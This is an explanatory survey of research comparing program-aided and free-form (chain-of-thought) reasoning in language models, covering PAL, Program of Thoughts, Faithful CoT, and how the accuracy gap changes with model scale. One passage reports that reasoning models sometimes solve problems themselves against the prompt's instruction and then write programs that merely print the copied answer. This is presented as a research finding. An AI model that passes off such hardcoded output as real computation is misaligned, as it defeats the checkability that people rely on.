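# How the accuracy advantage of program-aided over free-form reasoning changed with model scale

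## Free-form reasoning, program-aided reasoning and what "scale" means

In program-aided reasoning, a language model (a system such as GPT-4 that generates text) writes a short computer program, and the program's output is the answer. In free-form reasoning, better known as chain-of-thought, the model works through the problem in ordinary sentences and then states the answer itself. Researchers introduced both methods in 2022, and on the problems they tried that year, mostly school arithmetic and small logic puzzles, programs tended to produce more right answers. The program advantage is the accuracy of program-aided reasoning minus that of free-form reasoning, in percentage points, for the same model on the same problems. A model that solves 72 of 100 problems with programs and 60 in text has a program advantage of 12. The figure is negative when free-form reasoning is more accurate.

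### One problem written two ways

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the text method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without changing the model, they put a handful of worked examples before the question, each with a problem, reasoning steps and an answer. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, it followed the same pattern and produced steps and an answer for the new problem. They used the same eight handwritten examples for all but one of their arithmetic benchmarks.

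A problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, shows what comes out. Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money remains. In the chain-of-thought style, a solution runs like this:

> Olivia starts with $23. Five bagels at $3 each cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. So she has 23 − 15 = 8 dollars left. The answer is 8.

The model generates all of this text, including the 15 and the 8, without using a calculator. It produces the final 8 as it does the rest, by predicting what text should come next given the sentences before it.

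Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), wrote the solution to the same problem as a Python program. The comments on the right are additions for readers who do not program:

```python
money_initial = 23                         # dollars at the start
bagels = 5                                 # how many she buys
bagel_cost = 3                             # dollars per bagel
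money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost          # total price
money_left = money_initial - money_spent   # what remains
answer = money_left
```

The code contains neither the intermediate result, 15, nor the answer, 8. The model picks out three quantities from the story and writes down how they relate. A Python interpreter then multiplies, subtracts and returns 8. Gao and colleagues left the answers out of their worked examples so that the model would have no stated results to imitate. They also insisted on descriptive variable names because these tie the code to the things in the question, although the interpreter would run `a = 23` equally well.

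Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same method at almost the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Their programs could call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so a model could define an unknown interest rate as a variable, write an equation for it and have the library solve it. When they gave the model an instruction but no worked examples, it sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments inside the program instead of as code. Their crude fix was to lower the probability of the symbol that opens a Python comment.

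*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides this kind of problem-solving into planning (extracting the variables from the question and defining their relations) and execution (carrying out the plan to get the answer). In free-form reasoning the model does both, while in program-aided reasoning it plans and an external tool executes the plan.

Each stage can produce its own kind of error. A model that writes 5 × 3 = 18 has made an execution error, because the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong. A model that sets `bagel_cost` to 5, or forgets to subtract the total from $23, has made a translation error, because the program runs but does not express the problem. A program that cannot run also counts as a translation error. An interpreter removes execution errors but not translation errors, and it adds the risk that the code crashes.

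### Four designs in order of constraint

Reasoning formats range from free text to a program whose output is the answer. Designs in between impose some structure on the reasoning, but the model still produces the final answer.

Structured decomposition splits a problem into explicit sub-questions, which the model answers in turn. The best-known version is least-to-most prompting, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle. Four years ago Kody was half as old as Mohamed, who is now twice 30, and the model has to find Kody's age now. One prompt gets the model to list what it needs to know, starting with Mohamed's age. Another gets it to answer each item, so that Mohamed was 56 four years ago, Kody was 28, and Kody is now 32. Without code, the model still writes every intermediate number itself. Gao and colleagues also combined decomposition with code by keeping the prompt that lists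 the sub-questions and rewriting only the solving part in Python.

With optional code use, the model may call an interpreter while it reasons but writes the final answer itself, so some numbers in its text may come from executed code. Program of Thoughts works somewhat like this on one of its benchmarks, the multiple-choice algebra set AQuA. In one example, the program calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer options are clock times. Chen and colleagues therefore feed the 2.05 back to the model, which has to convert it to two hours and three minutes, add that to 11 a.m. and pick an option. The model can still make a mistake in these steps, even though the interpreter has done the harder calculation.

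| Design | What the model writes | Where the final answer comes from | Faithful by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | Steps and answer in prose | The model | No |
| Structured decomposition in text | Sub-questions, an answer to each, a final answer | The model | No |
| Optional code use | Prose, with calls to an interpreter if it makes any | The model | No |
| Program-aided reasoning | A program | An interpreter or solver | Yes |

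The rows are only roughly in order. A model that has an interpreter but never calls it is doing free-form reasoning, and a strict decomposition may constrain a model more than an unused interpreter does. Only the last row is sharply separated from the others. "Constrained design" is a convenient name for any system that forces reasoning into a form from which the answer follows mechanically, such as Python, logical formulas for a theorem prover or a planning language.

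The last column uses "faithful" as *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) does, for an explanation that accurately represents how the model reached its answer. The paper contrasts this with "plausible", which means only that people find the explanation convincing. A system is faithful by construction if it is built so that the answer can only be computed from the stated steps.

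Free-form reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the steps, because the model writes both as one continuous string of text. Lyu and colleagues show a chain-of-thought solution to a GSM8K problem whose final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the reasoning. Gao and colleagues got a similar result when they asked ChatGPT how many letters are in "intriguing". ChatGPT gave a wrong number, spelled the word out letter by letter when asked to explain, and kept the wrong number. Lyu and colleagues point out that least-to-most prompting has the same weakness, since its reasoning chain is entirely in natural language.

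### How far the guarantee reaches

Lyu and colleagues built a system, Faithful CoT, around the two-part structure. In the Translation stage, a language model turns the question into a reasoning chain that mixes comments and code. The comments contain the sub-questions, their dependencies, and the words of the problem that support each one. If a parking lot holds three cars and two more arrive, the sub-questions are how many cars there were, how many arrived, and how many there are now, which depends on the first two. In the Problem Solving stage, a deterministic solver executes the code. The solver is a Python interpreter for arithmetic, a planner for a household robot, and, for family relationships, a small engine that applies rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson".

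The guarantee covers only Problem Solving. Lyu and colleagues state explicitly that Translation, the step in which the model turns the question into a program, remains opaque. A reader of the bagel program can be certain that 8 came from 23, 5 and 3, but can't tell why the model chose to subtract, or whether it recognized a familiar puzzle and reproduced a stock solution.

The solver also does not check the facts it is given. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model in Faithful CoT supplies the densities of pears and water from memory and encodes them as facts in a logic language, and the solver compares them. The comparison is reliable, but the densities may be wrong. Another question in the same dataset, StrategyQA, asks whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The system correctly answered "True", but it relied on a false statement that Pakistan includes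 Afghanistan and India. Yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by accident. In an evaluation by Lyu and colleagues, human reviewers judged only 66.7% of the reasoning chains behind correct StrategyQA answers to be fully correct, compared with more than 90% for math word problems.

In this literature, "faithful" can also mean that a program represents the question correctly, and this sense is easily confused with the first. *Logic-LM* (2023), a system that translates logic puzzles for symbolic solvers, claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". An answer can still follow from a program that misstates the problem. Because the solver cannot check the translation, correct execution does not show that an answer reflects the original text. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of hard logic problems in Chinese, therefore compared independent translations by two models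 and added several rounds of auditing and expert review.

Recent reasoning models add a complication that the designers of program-aided methods did not face in 2022. These models are trained to think at length before answering, so they write a long trace in prose before they write the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 of these outputs from three models on scheduling tasks, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. In 85% of the traces, the model started solving the problem itself, trying out values and ruling them out, even though the prompt told it to leave that to the program.

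In most cases this was wasted effort, because the program then computed the answer again from scratch. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 copied some or all of the result from the trace, and 47 of those only printed it. For the bagel problem, such a program would be the single line `answer = 8`. It runs and is correct, and the answer still follows trivially from the program, but there are no steps to check. Testing outputs does not catch this, because every hardcoded program passed or failed according to whether the answer it copied was correct.

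The problem may be narrow, since 40 of the 47 cases came from one model on one task. It can also be partly fixed. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the specific times, people and places in two scheduling tasks with placeholder names, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Without those values, the model could not work out the answer itself, and the text spent on solving fell by 97% with no loss of accuracy. This works only where the values can be cleanly separated from the structure of the problem. The problem still means that "faithful by construction" guarantees only that the answer depends on the program, not that the program contains the reasoning.

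### Three things called scale

Whether the program advantage grows or shrinks "with scale" depends on which of three quite different changes the word refers to.

The narrowest meaning of scale is parameter count, the number of adjustable weights, within one family of models. Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion. Models in a family have much else in common, so differences between them can reasonably be attributed to size. Chain-of-thought reasoning brought gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. The program advantage is the difference between two abilities that both improve with size, so it can shrink even if program-aided reasoning gets no worse.

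More often, "scale" refers to successive generations of a model. Gao and colleagues, for example, ran PAL on `text-davinci-001`, `-002` and `-003`, three versions of GPT-3. Between generations, a developer may change the training data, tuning and size together, and may not publish any of the changes. Chen and colleagues list both `code-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-002` at 175 billion parameters, but found `text-davinci-002` clearly weaker at writing programs, which they attribute to its tuning to follow text instructions. Their table also lists GPT-4 at 175 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. Comparing these models with GPT-4 cannot isolate the effect of size.

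The third change is added reinforcement learning, further training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when the attempt succeeds. It need not change the parameter count, but it visibly changes how much the model writes before it answers. In the experiments of Amonkar and colleagues, one model's reasoning traces averaged 26,572 tokens (word fragments) and another's 1,892, while the bagel solution above needs a few dozen. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one model trained this way, analyzes its reasoning traces using categories from human problem-solving, including revising a first approach and verifying the result.

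The evidence falls into three groups of models that follow these changes only loosely:

- **GPT-3 and Codex**, the models of 2022. Codex was OpenAI's model for writing code, and PAL, Program of Thoughts and Faithful CoT all used its `code-davinci-002` version for their main experiments. OpenAI withdrew it in March 2023, so most researchers can no longer rerun them.
- **GPT-4-class models**, meaning GPT-4 and systems of comparable ability. These are instruct models: their developers tuned them to follow instructions but did not train them by reinforcement to reason at length.
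- **Reasoning models**, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which have had that training.

Moving from one group to the next changes several things at once, and often the benchmarks too. Also, once a model solves 95% of a test with free-form reasoning, program-aided reasoning can raise its score by at most 5 percentage points.

### Why the size of the advantage matters

People want checkable reasoning for reasons mostly unrelated to benchmark scores. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) explains that users who can see the assumptions and steps behind an answer can spot mistakes and decide whether the conclusion is justified, while developers can find where the model went wrong. Lyu and colleagues worry that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could lead a lawyer, for example, to trust a biased prediction that someone will reoffend.

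The claim in 2023 was that developers did not have to choose between checkability and accuracy, because the checkable design was also the more accurate one. With Codex, Faithful CoT beat chain-of-thought on nine of ten benchmarks, and Lyu and colleagues concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance. If the accuracy advantage disappears, checkability is the only remaining argument for constraint. If the advantage reverses, developers have to decide whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy. They already faced that choice on the tenth benchmark, StrategyQA, where the difficulty lies more in recalling facts than in reasoning from them. Free-form reasoning scored 72.5% on it and Faithful CoT 63.0%.

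## What the program advantage consists of

The accuracy advantage of program-aided reasoning could come from writing code or from running it in an interpreter. Writing Python might help a model plan better by forcing it to be explicit. Or the plans might be equally good in both formats, and the interpreter avoids calculation errors that the model would make. If the advantage comes from the interpreter, it should shrink as models learn to carry out long calculations reliably, but it may not shrink if writing code improves the plans.

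Program-aided reasoning changes both the format of the reasoning and what executes it, so comparing its accuracy with that of free-form reasoning cannot show how much each change contributes to the advantage. Separating the two effects requires a third condition, in which the model writes a program and then works out the program's output itself.

### Codex without its interpreter

Gao and colleagues tried a version of the middle case in 2022. They added the answer to the end of each worked example in the PAL prompt, so that Codex wrote a program for the new problem and then gave the answer itself, without the interpreter. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 72.0% with the interpreter, 65.6% with chain-of-thought, and 19.7% with no reasoning. They took this as support for their view that the main benefit comes from the interpreter.

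The test was harder on Codex than it looks, because the worked examples give the answer straight after the program, with no intermediate values. On the bagel problem, Codex would have had to write 8 without first writing 15, whereas a chain-of-thought solution includes the 15. The gap between 23.2% and 65.6% therefore reflects both the change from prose to code and the loss of written working. The experiment does show that Codex could not reliably run even a short program without writing out intermediate values.

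Other variants of the prompt suggest that the format matters too. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain-of-thought scored in the same comparison. Adding English comments to the single-letter programs raised it to 69.0%. Writing each program as a one-line expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, gave 47.8%. The interpreter runs all of these versions equally well, so the lost accuracy must come from Codex writing more wrong programs without the words and explicit steps that help a model plan.

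Arithmetic errors that a calculator can fix explain perhaps a third of the program advantage on GSM8K. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which giving chain-of-thought an external calculator raised Codex's score on that benchmark by 2.3 points. PAL raised it by 6.4 points. The rest of the advantage could come from better plans, or from fewer errors that a calculator would miss, such as carrying the wrong number from one sentence to the next.

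With larger numbers, most of the program advantage comes from correct arithmetic. Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1%, while PAL's fell only to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues then compared 25 pairs of Codex's chain-of-thought solutions to the easy and hard versions of the same question. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the errors on the hard versions were usually in the arithmetic.

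### The same problems by three routes

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026), Tong, Feng and colleagues ran the middle case with written working. They compared three routes from a problem to an answer:

| Route | Form of the steps | Who carries them out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | Prose, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program | The model, tracing the program in prose | 17.37% |
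| Executed code | The same Python program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

In the simulated route, the model writes a program, reasons through what it does and gives an answer, all in one response. The executed route runs that exact program, so any difference between the two routes must come from the execution. Tong and colleagues made the prompts for free-form reasoning and simulated code as alike as they could, so a difference between those two routes should come from the format.

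The study used 40 tasks with answers that a computer can check, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, paths through networks, and optimization problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Many tasks had adjustable difficulty, such as the number of digits in each number. The tasks yielded 1,113 distinct problems. Six models attempted each problem three times by every route, for 20,034 paired comparisons. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, which Mistral built for coding.

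Switching from prose to simulated code changed accuracy by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the program instead of simulating it added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71), so nearly all of the 31.6-point program advantage came from the interpreter. Across models, the effect of format ranged from −1.2 points for GPT-4o mini to +0.8 for Codestral, and the gain from execution ranged from about 24 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 37 for Codestral. The gap was wider on harder problems because accuracy fell faster when the model had to do the computation itself, whether in prose or in simulated code.

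The advantage varies widely between tasks. Six of the 40 tasks are NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. On these, executed code solved 69.7% of problems and simulated code 16.8%. Weighted by their number of problems, these six tasks account for about 17 of the 31 points. The Python installation included PuLP, an optimization library, so a few lines of code could hand the entire search to a solver. To simulate such a program, a model would have to reproduce the solver's search step by step, which is much harder than doing arithmetic carefully.

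Every route scored zero on ten other tasks (106 problems in total). This is odd, because they include sorting, which a correct Python program can do in one line. Their wording or grading may be at fault. These tasks add nothing to the gap, but they lower all three averages, so 48.84% is a poor guide to how well these models write programs in general.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether prose reasoning contains anything useful that code lacks. They had models translate their own programs into English, then asked the question again with either the translation or the original prose reasoning added. Both raised accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This is weaker support than the main comparison. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translations did worse than the original prose in every setting, by 13.3 points when the translator had no examples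 to imitate and by 4.5 in the best case. Clumsy translation may explain part of that gap, but the prose may also contain some information that the programs did not.

A small theorem accompanies the experiment. It treats each piece of reasoning as a core, which determines the answer, plus surface wording, which does not. Prose is assumed to have all the surface variation of code and some more on top. For a linear predictor, the expected squared error is then

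> error = error on the core + vᵀΣv

where Σ measures how much the wording varies and v how heavily the predictor relies on it. Since prose varies at least as much as code, it can never have the smaller error. But the assumption does nearly all the work here: it rules out from the start that the extra words tell the model anything. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when code leaves out something relevant or when prose carries a useful signal.

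### Slips and rescues

The gain from execution depends on three probabilities. A program is right if running it returns the correct answer, which happens with probability p. When the program is right, the model may still slip while simulating it, with probability s. When the program is wrong, the model may still reach the correct answer, called a rescue, with probability r.

Executed code succeeds exactly when the program is right, so its accuracy is p. Simulated code succeeds when the program is right and the model does not slip, or when the program is wrong and the model rescues it:

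> accuracy of simulated code = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting this from p gives

> gain from execution = ps − (1 − p)r

The accuracy gain from having an interpreter run the program is the probability that the program is right and the model's free-form answer is wrong, minus the probability that the program is wrong and the free-form answer is right. Problems that both methods get right or both get wrong don't affect the gain.

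Tong and colleagues found slips on 33.08% of attempts and rescues on 1.61%. The difference, 31.47 points, must equal the program advantage, because the identity holds for any model on any set of problems. The two rates behind these totals, s and r, are more informative. About 49 of every 100 programs were right, and the models failed to simulate 33 of those, so s was about 68%. Of the 51 wrong programs, the models rescued fewer than two, so r was about 3%.

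Tong and colleagues treat the 3% figure as an upper limit on genuine repair. A model may notice and repair a fault in its code, but it can also ignore the program and solve the problem directly from the question, and the data don't show which of the two happened.

The identity compares executed code with simulated code. The full program advantage over free-form reasoning also includes the effect of the format, which was 0.15 points here. This effect may be larger in other settings, as the trials with variable names and calculators suggest it was for Codex.

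With an interpreter, all the remaining errors are in the programs. Of the programs that failed, 70.4% ran to completion but returned a wrong answer, 11.6% crashed while running, 9.3% had invalid syntax and 8.7% exceeded the time limit. The mix varied by model, with crashes making up nearly a third of Mixtral's failures and timeouts nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A program can time out even when it expresses the problem correctly, if it searches too slowly. The high share of wrong answers matters because a system can detect a crash or timeout and ask the model to try again, but has no such signal when a program returns a plausible wrong number.

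These figures come from a setting that favors programs. Tong and colleagues tested only algorithmic problems with checkable answers and reliable Python execution, and they note that results may differ on vague or open-ended tasks. Their main experiment also does not fully cover frontier reasoning models. In a small run with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, executed code was again the most accurate, but by smaller margins.

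### What happens as models improve

Better models change p, s and r together, and these pull the gain in different directions.

A model that writes more correct programs has a higher p, which increases the gain because the interpreter has more correct programs to run and the model has fewer wrong ones to rescue. A model that simulates code more carefully has a lower s, which reduces the gain. If the models in the three-route experiment had written correct programs 90% of the time and slipped as often as before, execution would have gained them about 61 points. If they had written the same programs but slipped on only 10% of the correct ones, it would have gained them about 3.

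Progress in coding and progress in careful execution have opposite effects on the advantage, so it could grow or shrink as models improve, depending on which comes faster. But the effect of better coding is limited. Once nearly every program is right, p has little room left to grow, while s can still fall.

Only rescues can make the advantage negative, which happens when ps is smaller than (1 − p)r. For example, if a model writes correct programs for 90% of problems and finds the correct answer to half of the rest by other means, executing the programs lowers its accuracy when it slips on fewer than about 5.6% of the correct ones. This is most likely when problems are easy to reason through in prose but hard to express in code or, harder still, in formal logic.

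In the three-route data, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the six models at simulating code and gained the least from execution. In a side experiment on a quarter of the problems, xAI's coding model grok-code-fast-1 scored 47.7% with free-form reasoning, 47.7% with simulated code, and 56.0% with executed code. The 8-point advantage of executed code is doubtful because the percentages leave out responses that the researchers' software could not parse. The score is 159 out of 284 for executed code and 167 out of 350 for free-form reasoning. If the 66 missing programs count as failures, executed code drops to 45.4%, slightly below free-form reasoning.

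### Points gained and errors removed

Since a nearly perfect score leaves few points to gain, the program advantage can make an interpreter look less useful even when it still catches the same proportion of mistakes. Consider three invented models of increasing ability:

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Program-aided accuracy | Program advantage | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 80% | 20 points | Half |
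| Middle | 90% | 95% | 5 points | Half |
| Late | 98% | 99% | 1 point | Half |

The share of errors that programs remove is the program advantage divided by the error rate of free-form reasoning. The early model makes 40 errors per 100 problems with free-form reasoning and 20 with programs. The late model makes 2 with free-form reasoning and 1 with programs. The advantage falls by 95%, from 20 percentage points to 1, but programs remove half the errors for both models.

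The two measures, points gained and share of errors removed, can also rank real results differently. On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues report a program advantage of 6.4 points, or 19% of chain-of-thought's errors. On MultiArith, a set of 600 easier word problems, the advantage was only 3.3 points (from 95.9% to 99.2%), but it cut the number of wrong answers from about 25 to about 5, a reduction of 80%.

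Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and checks the answer will barely notice the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy, but the difference matters much more in a job of 100 steps that must all be right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes the whole job correctly 13% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that gets 99% right.

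The share of errors removed is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. On a benchmark of 600 problems, a change in three or four answers can then move it by many percentage points, and a few mistakes in the answer key create errors that no method can remove. A small advantage on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence either way about whether interpreters are still useful.

### How often models slip when they trace code

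Several recent benchmarks measure slips directly by giving the model a finished program and asking what the program does. The program is right by definition, so the test involves no planning and measures something close to s.

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested the task in its simplest form, using generated Python functions that only add, subtract, test for equality, loop, branch, and add or remove items from lists. The model saw four complete traces of a program on other inputs, then had to write out every step of a new run, with the line number and any variable that changed. A trace counted as correct only if every step matched the true one, and traces averaged about 126 steps.

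Accuracy rose sharply with model size. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 6.5% of traces right with 8 billion parameters, 42.4% with 70 billion and 63.0% with 405 billion. GPT-4o got 76.4%. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, o1 scored 92.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.1% in its thinking mode and 86.1% without it. Thinking made a larger difference for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which fell from 86.6% to 23.3% when Sun and colleagues made it skip its long reasoning.

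Scoring traces is stricter than scoring final answers, because a missing step makes a trace wrong even when the result is correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got only 60.6%, and Sun and colleagues often saw it leave out steps, such as the last check of a condition before a loop ends. In more serious mistakes, models copied lists wrongly from one step to the next, and small models misjudged comparisons as simple as `10 == 10`.

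All models did worse on longer traces. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from more than 95% on traces averaging 13 steps to 82% on traces averaging 246. Accuracy would fall with length even if the chance of a slip at each step stayed constant. A model that slips on average once in 1,000 steps, independently each time, would complete 126 steps without error 88% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never. A program can easily take that many steps, because a loop of a few lines may run thousands of times. The effect of length helps to reconcile the near-perfect scores on some tracing tests with the 68% slip rate in the three-route experiment, although that experiment also used weaker models.

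Testing only whether a model predicts a program's output can also overstate its ability to execute programs. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made one small change to each of a set of familiar functions, such as sorting and searching. For example, they turned `<` into `<=`. They chose changes that altered the output but kept the program about as complex. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, from 2023, correctly predicted the output of 91.7% of the original programs and 37.3% of the altered ones. In more than half of the altered cases it gave the original program's output, evidently because it recognized the function and recalled what such functions usually do.

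Newer models did this much less. GPT-4o was right on all the original list functions and 80.1% of the altered ones. On the altered functions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.2% and o3-mini scored 99.9%. Yang and colleagues also used randomly generated programs, which are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored about 98% or better on these. The programs were short, however. The random ones had at most 24 lines and worked on lists of three to five small numbers.

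With more varied inputs, reasoning models still made errors. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four of them 427 programs with 12 inputs each. Accuracy was between 85% and 98%, depending on the model, the set of programs and the type of input. The models failed nearly twice as often on extreme but valid inputs, such as very long strings or very large numbers, as on ordinary ones. (The paper calls its OpenAI model o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others, so that model's individual scores are best left aside.)

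Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 got the binary form of a very large round number wrong. Some programs were close to impossible to work through in prose, such as one that calls a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input through many rounds of bit operations. Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models a tool that corrected 58% of the computation errors. The other kinds of failure included misread inputs, wrong list positions, skipped statements and final answers that did not match the model's own correct working.

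Developers now train models on records of running programs. The model in *CWM* (2025), trained this way, was much more accurate on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, when it wrote out its working. It correctly predicted about 94% of outputs when it reasoned in ordinary language and 88% when it wrote a formal trace, but only about two-thirds when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning in ordinary language took an average of 1,164 tokens per problem, compared with 497 for the trace.

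*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) turns similar records from about 30 million functions and 35,000 competition programs into plain-language explanations and fine-tunes models on them. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) inserts print statements into programs to show intermediate values, then uses reinforcement learning to reward models for predicting those values as well as the final output. Such training should lower s. If it also makes models better at writing code, as it does according to the first paper's title, it will also raise p, and the two changes will have opposite effects on the gain from an interpreter.

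## Coding ability as a precondition: GPT-3-era models

With Codex, program-aided reasoning beat free-form reasoning on all 13 tasks that Gao and colleagues tried in 2022, by as little as 2.7 points and as much as 38.1. These are six of the 13:

| Task | Free-form | Program-aided | Program advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |
| GSM-Hard (the same problems with large numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 |
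| Colored Objects (which item is where in a row) | 86.3% | 95.1% | 8.8 |
| Date Understanding | 64.8% | 76.2% | 11.4 |
| Penguins in a Table | 79.2% | 93.3% | 14.1 |
| Object Counting | 73.0% | 96.7% | 23.7 |

On six other sets of word problems, programs had an advantage of between 2.7 and 7.0 points. In the last task, Repeat Copy, the model has to write things like the word "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through. Programs scored 21.8 points higher on it, but it has only 32 questions, so each one is worth about 3 points.

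Some of the errors that programs avoided were bookkeeping errors. In one question about a table of penguins, Codex's free-form reasoning stated that Bernard had been removed from the table but still counted him. In a date question, it gave the day after February 28, 2017 as February 29. A program deletes Bernard from a list or calls a calendar library to get the next day, and the interpreter stores the result for later steps. On Colored Objects, free-form accuracy fell as the row of objects got longer, while program-aided accuracy stayed close to 100%.

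### Who marked GSM-Hard

The largest advantage comes from GSM-Hard, a benchmark that takes most of its correct answers from programs Codex wrote. GSM-Hard changes a number in every GSM8K question, so all 1,319 questions needed new answers. Codex's program had solved the original question 71% of the time, and in those cases Gao and colleagues put the new number into the program and took the output as the correct answer. For the rest, they sampled up to 100 more programs per question until one solved the original, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

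A wrong program can solve the original question by luck. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 when it should multiply them gives the right answer, but it fails when one of the 2s is replaced with 3,921,772. Its wrong output would then become the official answer, and Codex would probably write the same wrong program again when tested and be marked correct. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. Such errors could inflate the programs' accuracy by a few points, but they can't explain a 38-point advantage.

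Most of the gap does seem to come from arithmetic, as the comparison of 25 solution pairs suggested, although its count of 16 nearly identical pairs is slightly too high. In a pair about contact lenses that Gao and colleagues marked as identical, Codex applied a discount in the hard version that it had ignored in the easy one, and failed to double the price. A second check, in which they put large numbers into the worked examples too, is more convincing. Free-form accuracy rose only from 23.3% to 23.8%, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the problem.

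Some of the questions also stopped making sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. Codex followed the original plan but answered −55,828,829 instead of the correct −46,593,607. A GSM-Hard score measures calculation with large numbers well, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often such numbers come up in real questions.

### Financial reports and forty attempts

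Chen and colleagues compared program-aided and free-form reasoning on seven datasets with Codex and found that programs were more accurate by about 12 points on average. The advantage was between 8.0 and 8.8 points on each of their four sets of math problems. It was 24.1 points on FinQA, which asks questions about company reports, and 19.0 on ConvFinQA, which puts such questions in a conversation. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to miscalculation of numbers in the millions, which appear in financial reports. The gap on FinQA was this large even though they accepted free-form answers within 0.1% of the right figure.

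The advantage of programs also varied by problem type within AQuA, the algebra set. Programs helped most with equations, symbolic manipulation, combinatorics and processes that repeat many times. On plain arithmetic, probability and geometry, programs and free-form reasoning did about equally well. This is consistent with the interpreter, helped by an algebra library, doing what Codex could not do reliably in prose and adding little where the sums are easy.

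Both teams also tried majority voting, in which the model solves each problem 40 times and the most common answer wins. The effect on the program advantage was very different on easy and hard arithmetic:

| Codex | Advantage, one attempt | Advantage, 40 attempts with voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Gao and colleagues) | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K (Chen and colleagues) | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| FinQA (Chen and colleagues) | 24.1 | 23.7 |

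Voting corrects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a multiplication that the model gets wrong nearly every time. So in 2022, voting over 40 free-form solutions could recover most of the advantage of program-aided reasoning on school arithmetic without an interpreter, but not on financial figures.

The programs still failed often, almost always because the model had translated the problem into code incorrectly. Chen and colleagues read 198 failures on TAT-QA, another financial dataset. In 47% the program used the wrong values from the report, in 33% it combined the values incorrectly, and in 15% it did both. The remaining 5% looked correct to them.

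Differences of a few points between the two papers mean little. On SVAMP, which contains simple word problems, Codex's programs scored 79.4% with Gao and colleagues' prompt and 85.2% with Chen and colleagues', for advantages over free-form reasoning of 4.6 and 8.8 points. Chen and colleagues picked their worked examples separately for each dataset, using a validation set. Gao and colleagues mostly reused examples from earlier chain-of-thought work, so their comparison of the two formats is cleaner.

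### Beyond arithmetic

Lyu and colleagues applied the method to other kinds of problem. They report that Faithful CoT, using Codex, improved on the accuracy of chain-of-thought by 6.3% on math word problems, 3.4% on planning for a household robot, 5.5% on questions that need several facts, and 21.4% on family relationships. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

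The family puzzles suit a solver particularly well because it can apply its kinship rules as many times as necessary. The worked examples needed two or three steps, but the test questions needed up to ten. The 5.5% figure is an average over three datasets and includes the loss on StrategyQA.

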